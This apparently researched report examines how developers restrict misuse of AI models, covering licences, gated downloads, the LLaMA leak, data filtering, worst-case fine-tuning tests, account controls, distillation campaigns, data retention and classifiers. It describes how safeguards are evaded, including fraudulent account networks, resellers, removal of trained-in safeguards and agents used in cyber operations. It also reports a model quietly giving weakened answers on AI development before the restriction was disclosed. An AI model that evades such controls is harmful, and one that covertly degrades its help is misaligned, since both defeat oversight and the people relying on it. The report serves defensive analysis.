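Even people who receive the terms may be free to ignore some of them. Copyright protects work that a person has created, and Henderson and Lemley argue that under American law a model's weights probably don't qualify. People choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets the weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably a method for turning an input into an output.

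Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from ordinary compiled software, which copyright protects even though nobody can read its ones and zeros. They argue that a person wrote the program from which the computer produced the compiled code, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

The developer probably owns the copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can run the model with another program. It could argue that the weights contain a copy of the training data, but it doesn't own most of that data, and the argument would help the writers and artists who are suing AI companies for copying their work. The model's answers are also hard to claim, because the US Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without human creative input, and most developers give the user whatever rights exist in the answers.

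Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover someone who finds a model's answers, or an unofficial copy of its weights, online. American copyright law can also override a contract that tries to recreate copyright. The lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the songs, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control copying. Courts in other parts of the country enforce such contracts more readily, so a developer's chances might depend on where it sues.

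Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training a competing model are the most vulnerable, while some narrow terms against harmful use might survive. In 2026, Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on copyright in weights. They propose a rewritten Apache licence with Meta's Llama 4 usage policy attached, which would at least remove the contradiction in Qwen's terms. Their version also grants permission under the developer's "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone. The wider wording would help only if the developer already has some other right in the weights.

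In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, although people were using open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models in this way.

### What weak terms can still do

Terms that might fail in court can still change behaviour. Klyman expects most companies to comply because of the legal risk, and notes that most users don't want to generate forbidden content. A company with lawyers may well obey a doubtful term to avoid becoming the test case. But the same caution can lead the company to choose a model without a usage policy, and Klyman suggests that some developers leave one out for this reason. The terms also deter legitimate users such as hospitals more than criminals such as ransomware gangs, who are more likely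 to misuse a model.

The developer of a hosted model can cite its terms as the reason for closing an account. In January 2024 OpenAI cited its usage policies when it banned the developer of a bot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and it did not need a court to rule on ownership. Outsiders can rarely tell how consistently companies enforce their terms. Klyman cites a study in which only eight of 14 developers disclosed whether users could appeal against enforcement decisions, and Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI.

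Terms may also shape what people regard as acceptable. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), the original proposal for these licences, presented them both as legally enforceable limits and as a way to spread norms alongside legislation. The norms may prove more durable than the legal limits. The overlap that McDuff and colleagues found suggests that developers agree on much of what to discourage, though nobody has shown that users behave differently as a result.

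Despite these benefits, usage policies hinder outside researchers, who often have to make a model do forbidden things to test its safeguards. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid. A law against fake intimate images, for example, has the advantage of also applying to people who never saw the licence.

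### The reported military use of Llama

A licence can do little to prevent misuse once someone has the weights. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite an allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

If the allegation is true, Meta could say publicly that the use was unauthorised, terminate the licence, refuse to give the researchers later models, and ask websites to remove unofficial copies. It couldn't monitor what the researchers did on their own computers or switch off their copy. To sue, it would have to identify them, show that they had accepted the terms or that it held copyright in the weights, and find a court whose orders a foreign military would obey.

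Meta already knew the limits of asking websites to remove copies. In March 2023 it sent GitHub a copyright notice about unofficial copies of Llama. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. The licence did make clear that Meta had not approved military use, which may help the company's reputation.

### A checklist for drafting a term

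Before adding a forbidden use to a licence or policy, the person drafting it can work through these points with a lawyer:

1. Describe something that an outsider could notice. "Do not use the model for harmful medical purposes" gives nobody anything to check. "Do not offer the model to the public as a source of diagnoses unless a licensed doctor reviews each one" describes a product that a patient or a competitor could report.
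2. Decide who will look for breaches and where. On a hosted model this may be the team that reviews accounts. For downloaded weights it will mostly be members of the public, so give them an address for reports and someone to read them.
3. Define the words that people will argue about, and write in exceptions for legitimate work such as safety testing. "Heavy machinery" needed a definition.
4. Get a recorded agreement before giving access, showing who accepted which version of the terms and when. The developer will need this record if copyright fails and only a contract claim is left.
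5. Put the restriction in the licence, or attach it and state that it is binding. Don't publish the model under Apache 2.0 or MIT and forbid things on a separate web page.
6. Make compliance a condition of the permission where the law allows, instead of a separate promise. Don't assume that this settles whether there is a copyright to license.
7. Require people to include the restriction with every copy and altered version, and make that easy. Supply a ready-made file to include and a licence label that software can read, since much of the drift that Jewitt and colleagues found looks like carelessness.
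8. Name a response that the developer can actually carry out, such as closing an account or asking a website to remove a copy, and say how someone can appeal.
9. If nobody could detect a breach or do anything about it, move the sentence to the guidance for users and don't count it as a safeguard. If the harm is serious, the developer needs a technical restriction or should reconsider releasing the weights.

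## Approval before download

Because many people never read a licence, some developers make users request a model before they can download it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, calls such a model gated. The developer then has a record of who asked for the model and can refuse requests, but cannot control the files once someone has copied them.

### How a gated download works

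Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the platform's guide for developers and users, describes the process:

1. The user logs in to a Hugging Face account, opens the model's page in a browser and clicks a button to request access. This shares their username and email address with the developer.
2. The developer can add questions to the form. The guide's sample form has fields for the user's company, country and intended use, and a box to tick promising that the use is non-commercial.
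3. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets access immediately. Under manual approval the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it. A rejected user can't apply again unless the developer reopens the matter.
4. The approved user downloads the files in the browser, or with a token, which works like a password for software.
5. The developer can download a report that lists each applicant's username, the name on their profile, their email address, and the time and status of the request. The answers to any extra questions are in the model's settings.

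The developer learns who asked for the model and what they said they wanted it for, but not what they did with it. The list of requests can serve as the record of agreement that a contract claim needs, and it lets the developer email users about a serious defect. Automatic approval is enough for both purposes, but it doesn't keep anyone out.

Hugging Face tells users that developers have "complete control over model access" and can block them at any time without notice, but this is true only of the files on Hugging Face. According to *deploy gated model*, a guide from the cloud company Exoscale, a customer who wants to run a gated model on Exoscale's computers supplies a token from an approved user during setup. Exoscale then uses its own stored copy, so the model should keep running even if the developer withdraws the approval.

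### How common gating is

Most downloads need no approval. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to study downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The logs lacked some details, so they collected these for the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contained 2,875 models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators checked by hand whether users had to share a username and email address, meet some other requirement, or do neither.

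In 2025, gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in the sample. Models that only required users to accept conditions made up 2.4%, and those that also required users to share information made up 1.2%. Both figures were 0.0% up to 2022. Longpre and colleagues conclude that gating is on the rise. It did rise over the whole period, but the larger category peaked at 3.3% in 2024 and then fell. Because the percentages count downloads rather than models, one popular model family can change them substantially. Meta's Llama models are gated and DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly aren't, so the growing popularity of Chinese models may explain the fall.

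These figures don't show how often developers turn people away, because the annotators didn't record whether approval was automatic or manual. The figures probably also leave out some of the models with the strictest gating. Hugging Face says developers often use gating to give researchers early access before a wider release, but a model with 50 approved users is unlikely to be among the week's 200 most popular.

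Unofficial copies further complicate the count. Groups that compress or convert other developers' models for easier use accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, and a repackaged version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most popular. Hugging Face's settings apply to one model page at a time, so a converted copy is gated only if the person who uploads it sets up a new gate.

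### The open-weight releases of late 2026

The leading developers of open-weight models seem not to require approval before download. Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November for anyone to run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model on December 1 as "fully open-weights". *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download Ergo from Hugging Face, run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Each model has its own licence, but neither company appears to vet the people who download its model.

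These models are powerful. Amazon reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public test of programming ability, while GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, scored 71.2. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead on Amazon's private software tasks, scoring 80.8 to Ergo's 65.4 and Kimi's 58.6.

Z.ai came closer to requiring approval when it gave selected partners a two-week preview of GLM-5.3. The weaknesses of gating matter less in that arrangement, because only a small group has to keep the files private, and only briefly.

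### Who is asking?

Hugging Face's guide doesn't describe any check on an applicant's identity. The name in the developer's report comes from the applicant's profile, and the answers about employer and purpose are whatever the applicant typed. Manual approval lets a developer reject an obviously false application, but the developer may not be able to tell a plausible false answer from a true one.

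A developer that wants stronger checks has to carry them out outside Hugging Face, which lets developers screen people on their own website and then approve the matching accounts with a script. Hugging Face's example is the first release of Llama 2, when users had to apply through Meta. In principle, a developer could use this method to require proof of identity or a letter from an employer. Someone would have to read the documents, so the method could work for a hundred laboratories but would hardly be practical for a million hobbyists.

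Hugging Face also offers a setting that blocks users in the European Union from a gated model, for use when the licence excludes them, as Llama 4's does. The setting uses the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to estimate a user's location. This is a reasonable way to tell honest users that the licence doesn't cover them, but an IP address doesn't prove where someone is.

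Honest applicants may have to wait for approval even when copies of the same model are available without it. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained that requests for several Llama models had gone unanswered for some time. Another user replied that ungated copies were available on the same platform. One thread is not enough to establish how common such delays are.

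### The LLaMA leak

Meta's first LLaMA models are the best-known case of model weights leaking despite an approval process. Meta announced the models on February 24, 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

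Meta told the news site The Verge that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Within weeks of the leak, programmers had adapted the smallest model to run on a laptop.

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June 2023 to criticise the release, warning of fraud, malware and harassment. The leak also made it easier for hobbyists and researchers to experiment with language models, and much of what they built was useful. LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of what would happen if a much more capable model leaked. But the case does show that an approval requirement can fail quickly. Although Meta had chosen a fairly narrow group of users and asked them to agree to restrictive terms, it controlled who had the model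 for only about a week.

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it made the weights widely available and permitted most commercial use. It still required people to fill in a form, but by then the form served more to get their agreement to the licence than to restrict the model to researchers.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose a developer approves 1,000 users, and each has a 0.5% chance of passing on the files, whether deliberately or through carelessness. Each user then has a 99.5% chance of keeping them private. If the users act independently, the chance that all 1,000 do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

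- Chance of no leak: 0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%
- Chance of at least one leak: 1 − 0.007 ≈ 0.993, or about 99%

Even if the developer is right to trust 995 of its 1,000 users, it can lose control of the model if one of the other five publishes a copy. The next table gives the chance of at least one leak for other numbers of users, and for users who are ten times as reliable.

| Approved users | Each has a 0.5% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.05% chance of leaking |
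|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

The 0.5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. The most important assumption is that users decide independently whether to leak a model. Suppose instead that half of all models are so uninteresting that nobody passes them on, while each user of any other model has a 1% chance of leaking it. The average is still 0.5% per user, but the chance that a given model leaks falls to about 50%, because users' decisions now all depend on how interesting the model is. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks the model or nobody does, the chance of a leak is only 0.5%.

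This offers little reassurance to a developer with a dangerous model, because the models that most need restricted access are likely to be the ones people most want to pass on. The developer should therefore assume that its own model is in the more tempting half. It gains more by approving fewer people. Ten partners who need the model for two weeks are a tolerable risk under either column of the table, and they also have less time to leak it.

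The size of a model's files does little to restrict access. Moonshot AI's download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Anyone with a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into them, and Özcan and colleagues point out that users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident while adapting a model. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore needs protection that still works after people alter the model. One option is to avoid teaching the model the dangerous material.

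O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from institutions including AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. To filter the data, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. They also trained models on unfiltered data for comparison.

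The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones on the restricted topics and about the same on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By the researchers' measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after the main training. Those safeguards mostly train a model not to use knowledge it still contains, whereas an attacker has to add the missing knowledge to a filtered model.

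The main weakness is that filtered models could still use the missing dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore protects best against people who can't find the material themselves or wouldn't recognise it. The tests also measured knowledge as a proxy for the ability to cause harm, so they didn't show whether anyone could carry out an attack.

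It is uncertain how well the results apply to the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. A developer also has to choose the forbidden topics before training the model, because correcting a serious mistake could require retraining it.

Filtering training data looks much less promising for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, where the relevant text is fairly specialised. A model that can read code, spot mistakes and write programs already has most of the skills it needs to attack software. Removing everything that teaches those skills would ruin the model for ordinary programming.

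### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer can also assume that someone will remove a model's safeguards, and remove them privately before release to test how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had delayed the release for more safety tests.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems.

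Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level in both fields under the company's Preparedness Framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a better test than asking the original model for dangerous help and counting its refusals, because users may remove those refusals after release. It also has an advantage over approval because the result doesn't depend on who downloads the model. But OpenAI could test only the methods it thought of, with the tools and money it had at the time. Someone may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to better software, when it is too late to reconsider the release.

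When developers compare a new model with other open-weight models, each can truthfully say that its model adds only a little to what people can already download, but after ten such releases the total may be large. A developer can guard against this by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with its High level, and refusing to publish any model that exceeds it.

Outsiders can't assume that every developer runs such a test. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

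### Withholding the weights

If the altered model turns out to be too dangerous, an approval form won't make it safe to release. The developer can instead withhold the weights and offer a hosted version. It can still let a few researchers work with the weights on computers it controls, so they never need their own copy.

Withholding the weights doesn't have to be permanent. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 after it had launched the newer Grok 4. Whatever xAI's reasons, a developer can use the same delay as a safety measure. If people can already download several models that are at least as capable in every area of concern, publishing an old one adds little to what an attacker can do. Before publishing, the developer should test an altered version of the old model against those alternatives, because the old model may be unusually good at something dangerous even if it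 is ordinary in most respects.

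## Accounts, limits and monitoring on a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model's weights can check users before they send any requests, and can then check every request. A new user usually opens an account and pays, then sends requests that the developer can count, store and review. Controls applied early in this process are automatic and cheap to run, but reveal little about what a person intends. Later controls reveal more, but they intrude further on privacy and often work only after the model has answered. Classifiers run alongside all these controls and can block a request as it arrives.

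| Control | What the developer can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation | An email address, perhaps a phone number, and details of the device and connection | One person with many accounts |
| Payment check | The card or bank account, and whether other accounts share it | Stolen cards, and people who pay on someone else's behalf |
| Identity check | A document with a name and a face | Forged or borrowed documents, and whoever uses the account afterwards |
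| Regional block | Where the connection and the billing address appear to be | People who connect through another country |
| Rate and spending limits | How much one account uses | How much a group of accounts uses, and harm that takes only a few requests |
| Logging | Requests and answers, with their times and accounts | What people do with the answers elsewhere |
| Review for misuse | Suspicious patterns across many requests | Misuse that resembles ordinary work |
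| Suspension and appeal | The account's history and the user's explanation | The same person returning under another name |

### Opening an account

A developer learns very little about a person from an email address or a card number. It learns more by comparing accounts, since 50 accounts that pay with the same card probably don't belong to 50 different customers. Asking everyone for a passport would make extra accounts harder to open, but the developer would then have to protect all that passport data, and it would lose honest users who don't have a passport or don't want to send it.

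Special offers need closer checks than ordinary accounts because a benefit such as a student discount gives people a reason to fake their eligibility. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-up companies, and it has tightened verification for all three.

Even a perfect check at sign-up wouldn't stop someone from using a login stolen from a genuine customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse in 2026 involved stolen or misused credentials from business customers. Such an account belongs to a real company with a good payment record, so the developer has to notice a change in how the account is used.

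Regional blocks have a similar weakness. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A block based on internet addresses can turn away some users in China, but it can't identify a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, because an address doesn't show who owns the company. A user's location doesn't establish their nationality either, and Anthropic was unable to check nationality in June 2026. The block can also stop a student in Shanghai who only wants help with an essay.

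### Why a limit per account does not limit a group

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, and a spending limit caps its bill. Both slow down someone who uses a single account to keep rewording a forbidden request, hoping one version will work, and both contain the damage from a stolen login. A developer can also start new customers on low limits and raise the limits as they build up a record. Neither limit prevents a harm that takes only a few requests, and a person with enough accounts can avoid both.

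Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes what a group can collect this way. In February the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. An exchange is a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average is modest:

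- 16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted 30 days, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which an office worker using Claude for emails and spreadsheets could easily match.

Usage varied widely around the average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so even if it had 999, each averaged about 3,400 exchanges. A strict limit might have slowed those accounts, but many legitimate businesses use the model just as heavily.

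Now suppose a developer tries to solve the problem with a stricter limit for everyone. Anthropic found one network that was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. To hold a network of that size to a million exchanges a month, the developer would need this limit:

- 1,000,000 exchanges ÷ 20,000 accounts = 50 exchanges per account per month
- 50 ÷ 30 days ≈ 1.7 exchanges per day

Hardly anyone would pay for a model that answered only two questions a day, so the developer does better to set one limit for the whole group of accounts. To do that, it first has to work out which accounts belong together.

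Anthropic did this mostly with information about the requests, such as internet addresses and technical details of the connections. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection harder to see, but details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The wording of a single request helped much less. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as an honest customer might. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

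Linking accounts can also group people by mistake. Students at one university may share an internet address and send nearly identical questions the night before an assignment is due. A developer that treated them as one group could cut off a whole class.

The February figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused and used the episode to argue for controls on chip exports. Anthropic could count the exchanges and accounts in its own records. It inferred who was behind them, and expressed high confidence in that inference partly because other companies had seen the same activity. It had no comparable way to measure how much the answers improved the rival models.

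Detecting a campaign to collect a model's answers doesn't recover the answers already collected. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The developer can also make each answer less useful for training. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company blocked a publicly documented way of extracting Claude's reasoning, but at first only for API accounts opened on or after the model's launch. Existing accounts keep the old behaviour until later models come out, because some customers' software depends on it. This also leaves the technique open to any distiller who already had an account.

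### When someone else sells the access

All these controls apply to the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. Many businesses buy access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, and the developer may not know who those customers are. Other people use the model through an app built by another company. A firm that makes accounting software might send questions from 50,000 bookkeepers through a single account. If one of them is a fraudster, that person's requests are a tiny part of the traffic, and closing the account would also cut off the other 49,999.

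The app's maker can reduce this problem by labeling each request with a code that distinguishes the user without naming them. The developer can then limit or block one user. But the developer has to trust the app's maker to assign the codes honestly and to know something about its users.

Unauthorised resellers have no reason to cooperate. Anthropic reports that the three Chinese developers reached Claude through commercial services that resell access to leading models. These services spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms, and replace accounts that Anthropic bans. The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, some of whom may not have known they were using a forbidden service.

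Because no single company sees all of a reseller's traffic, Anthropic now shares technical signs of distillation with cloud providers, other AI developers and the authorities. A cloud company can also enforce a developer's rules without revealing who its customers are. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks requests to a model that requires data storage if the customer has switched storage off.

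### Keeping the conversations

That storage requirement is fairly new. Some business customers had arranged zero data retention, under which Anthropic didn't store their prompts or the model's answers, except where it had to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could see that a request had triggered one. But it couldn't compare that request with many others that had each seemed harmless.

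From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including when customers used them through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six such models by November 9. The rule changed nothing for the free and paid consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. Anthropic expected the data to help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. It promised not to train models on the data.

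According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the conversations by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each review is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. This deadline protects customers, but if investigators notice a slow campaign in its third month, the first month's requests may already be gone.

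Many customers objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, so companies that had negotiated one lost its protection if they wanted the new models. Banks, hospitals, law firms and others told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and giving even one approved Anthropic reviewer access could break those rules.

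### Moving the data to the customer

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) at the start of September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Conversations go into cloud storage that the customer controls and are encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as a stolen login or work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

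According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, when the scan finds something, the system creates an alert, called a Safety Case, which contains neither the prompts nor the answers. The customer's security staff can then investigate, but employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations. The customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

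EFS opened as a public beta on November 23, 2026, for eligible customers only. It works on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's platform will follow. In the meantime, Anthropic has been offering some eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for their internal business software. This arrangement is temporary, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. Everyone else using these models is still subject to the 30-day rule, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

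Anthropic describes EFS as giving customers the same privacy as zero retention. Popular AI (2026) had already disputed this in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, when the plan was only a rumour, arguing that where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether it exists. The objection still holds, because a thief could steal the copy from the customer's storage and a court could order the customer to produce it. For a bank that already guards millions of similar records, this may be a small extra risk and much easier to accept than a copy at Anthropic, but EFS doesn't satisfy a company that wanted no record at all.

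EFS should work best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen, or whose AI agent has started breaking into other systems, wants to know and can act quickly. If the bank's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert goes to the organisation with the most reason to explain it away, and Anthropic can't read the conversations to check. Anthropic still has its real-time classifiers, can close the account, and chooses who is eligible, so this weakness is probably tolerable for large regulated businesses, but it would be serious if EFS were available to anyone who could pay.

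On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems. This may also make campaigns that use several platforms harder to detect. If a reseller split its traffic evenly between three platforms, each company would see only a third of the pattern unless they compared their findings.

### What the monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse and weapons development. CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds cases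 linked to Iran and Yemen. Anthropic again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among other companies, of copying its models.

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in many of the cyber operations, people mostly supervised while the AI did the work. In one operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Stored conversations are most useful in cases like this, because a request to sort a list of passwords looks very different once a reviewer knows where the list came from. But an operation that Anthropic "disrupted" may already have done harm.

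A separate analysis by Anthropic draws on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and human investigators found others. The total can't tell anyone what share of the misuse Anthropic catches, because that also depends on the number of accounts it missed:

- If Anthropic caught 90% of the accounts, there were about 924 in all and it missed about 92.
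- If it caught 10%, there were 8,320 and it missed 7,488.

Anthropic would have published the same figure of 832 accounts in either case. A higher number next year could mean more misuse, better detection or simply more customers. The accounts it caught are also unlikely to be typical, since careless people are easier to catch. Anthropic concludes from them that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they organise AI agents to do the work than for their technical skill. That may be true, but the sample can't rule out a group of experts whom Anthropic never detected.

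Cases discovered independently of Anthropic would be better evidence. Suppose police and victims found 20 attacks that used Claude, and Anthropic had already flagged 15 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of about 75%, if the 20 were typical and the police hadn't learned of them from Anthropic. In practice, the police would have learned of many cases from Anthropic, because it shares what it finds with the authorities.

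### Closing an account and hearing an appeal

When a reviewer decides that an account is probably breaking the rules, the developer can close it or take a smaller step, such as lowering its limits, asking for identification or, if the account belongs to an app, blocking the one user responsible. The smaller steps suit uncertain cases, since a mistaken ban could shut down a hospital's software. If the account is attacking somebody's network, the developer should suspend it before investigating further.

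A suspended customer needs to know roughly what they did wrong to contest the suspension. The developer has a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would also show a real attacker which signals to avoid. One compromise is to give the customer the rule and the dates of the suspicious activity but not the method of detection. The appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision.

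The person reviewing the appeal also needs the evidence. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for more than 30 days, but it may delete on schedule the harmless ones around them, which might show that a customer was repairing a system rather than attacking it. A developer should preserve the surrounding record when it suspends an account. Under EFS the customer holds the conversations and would have to supply them, so the reviewer would need a way to check whether the customer had left anything out.

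Bans hurt honest customers much more than the people they are meant for. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can replace a banned one the same day, while a small company may run its whole product on a single account. If a developer has good evidence that a group of accounts belongs together, it should close them all at once, because closing them one at a time could let the reseller learn what gave each one away. An established customer with a single suspicious alert should normally hear from a person before losing access.

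## Blocking some requests or sending them to a weaker model

A classifier can take one part of a model's ability away from nearly everyone and leave the rest available, whereas closing an account takes the whole model away from one customer. Classifiers allowed Anthropic to sell Claude Fable 5 to the public even though it has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and so is just as good at breaking into computers.

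### What happens to a request

Fable 5 handles requests that don't trigger a classifier, such as one to sort photographs by date. If a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the customer. Opus 4.8 may then help with part of the request or refuse. The classifiers also check what Fable 5 writes, so a harmful answer can trigger one even if the request looked innocent.

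Programmers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request returns a refusal that names the classifier responsible, according to claudekit, a website that summarises Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic doesn't charge for a request it refuses before the model has written anything.

Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic at first weakened answers on the last subject without telling users, then apologised and made the restriction visible.

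Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when flagged requests got no answer, though the testers weren't trying to get past the classifiers. With the fallback to a weaker model switched on, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Customers whose requests are flagged can therefore still get help with the subject, but only about as much as Opus 4.8 would give.

Sending a flagged request to a second model is safe only if that model is weak in the subject of the request. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company was sending flagged biology requests from its newest Fable model to Opus 5, but it still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. This may be because newer Opus models are too capable at cybersecurity. On one cybersecurity test, the company found that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, ahead of the restricted Mythos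 5.1 at 61.7%. As a developer's ordinary models improve, it may have to use a fallback that is further behind its newest model, and customers will notice the drop in capability more.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

After the relaunch in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
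|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Trying to break into a company's network at the company's request, to test its defences | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Checking which services an organisation exposes to the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
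| Benign use | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic sorts requests by how much more they help attackers than defenders. Some prohibited work has legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading their own detection software, but Anthropic blocks help with this because real attackers do it so often.

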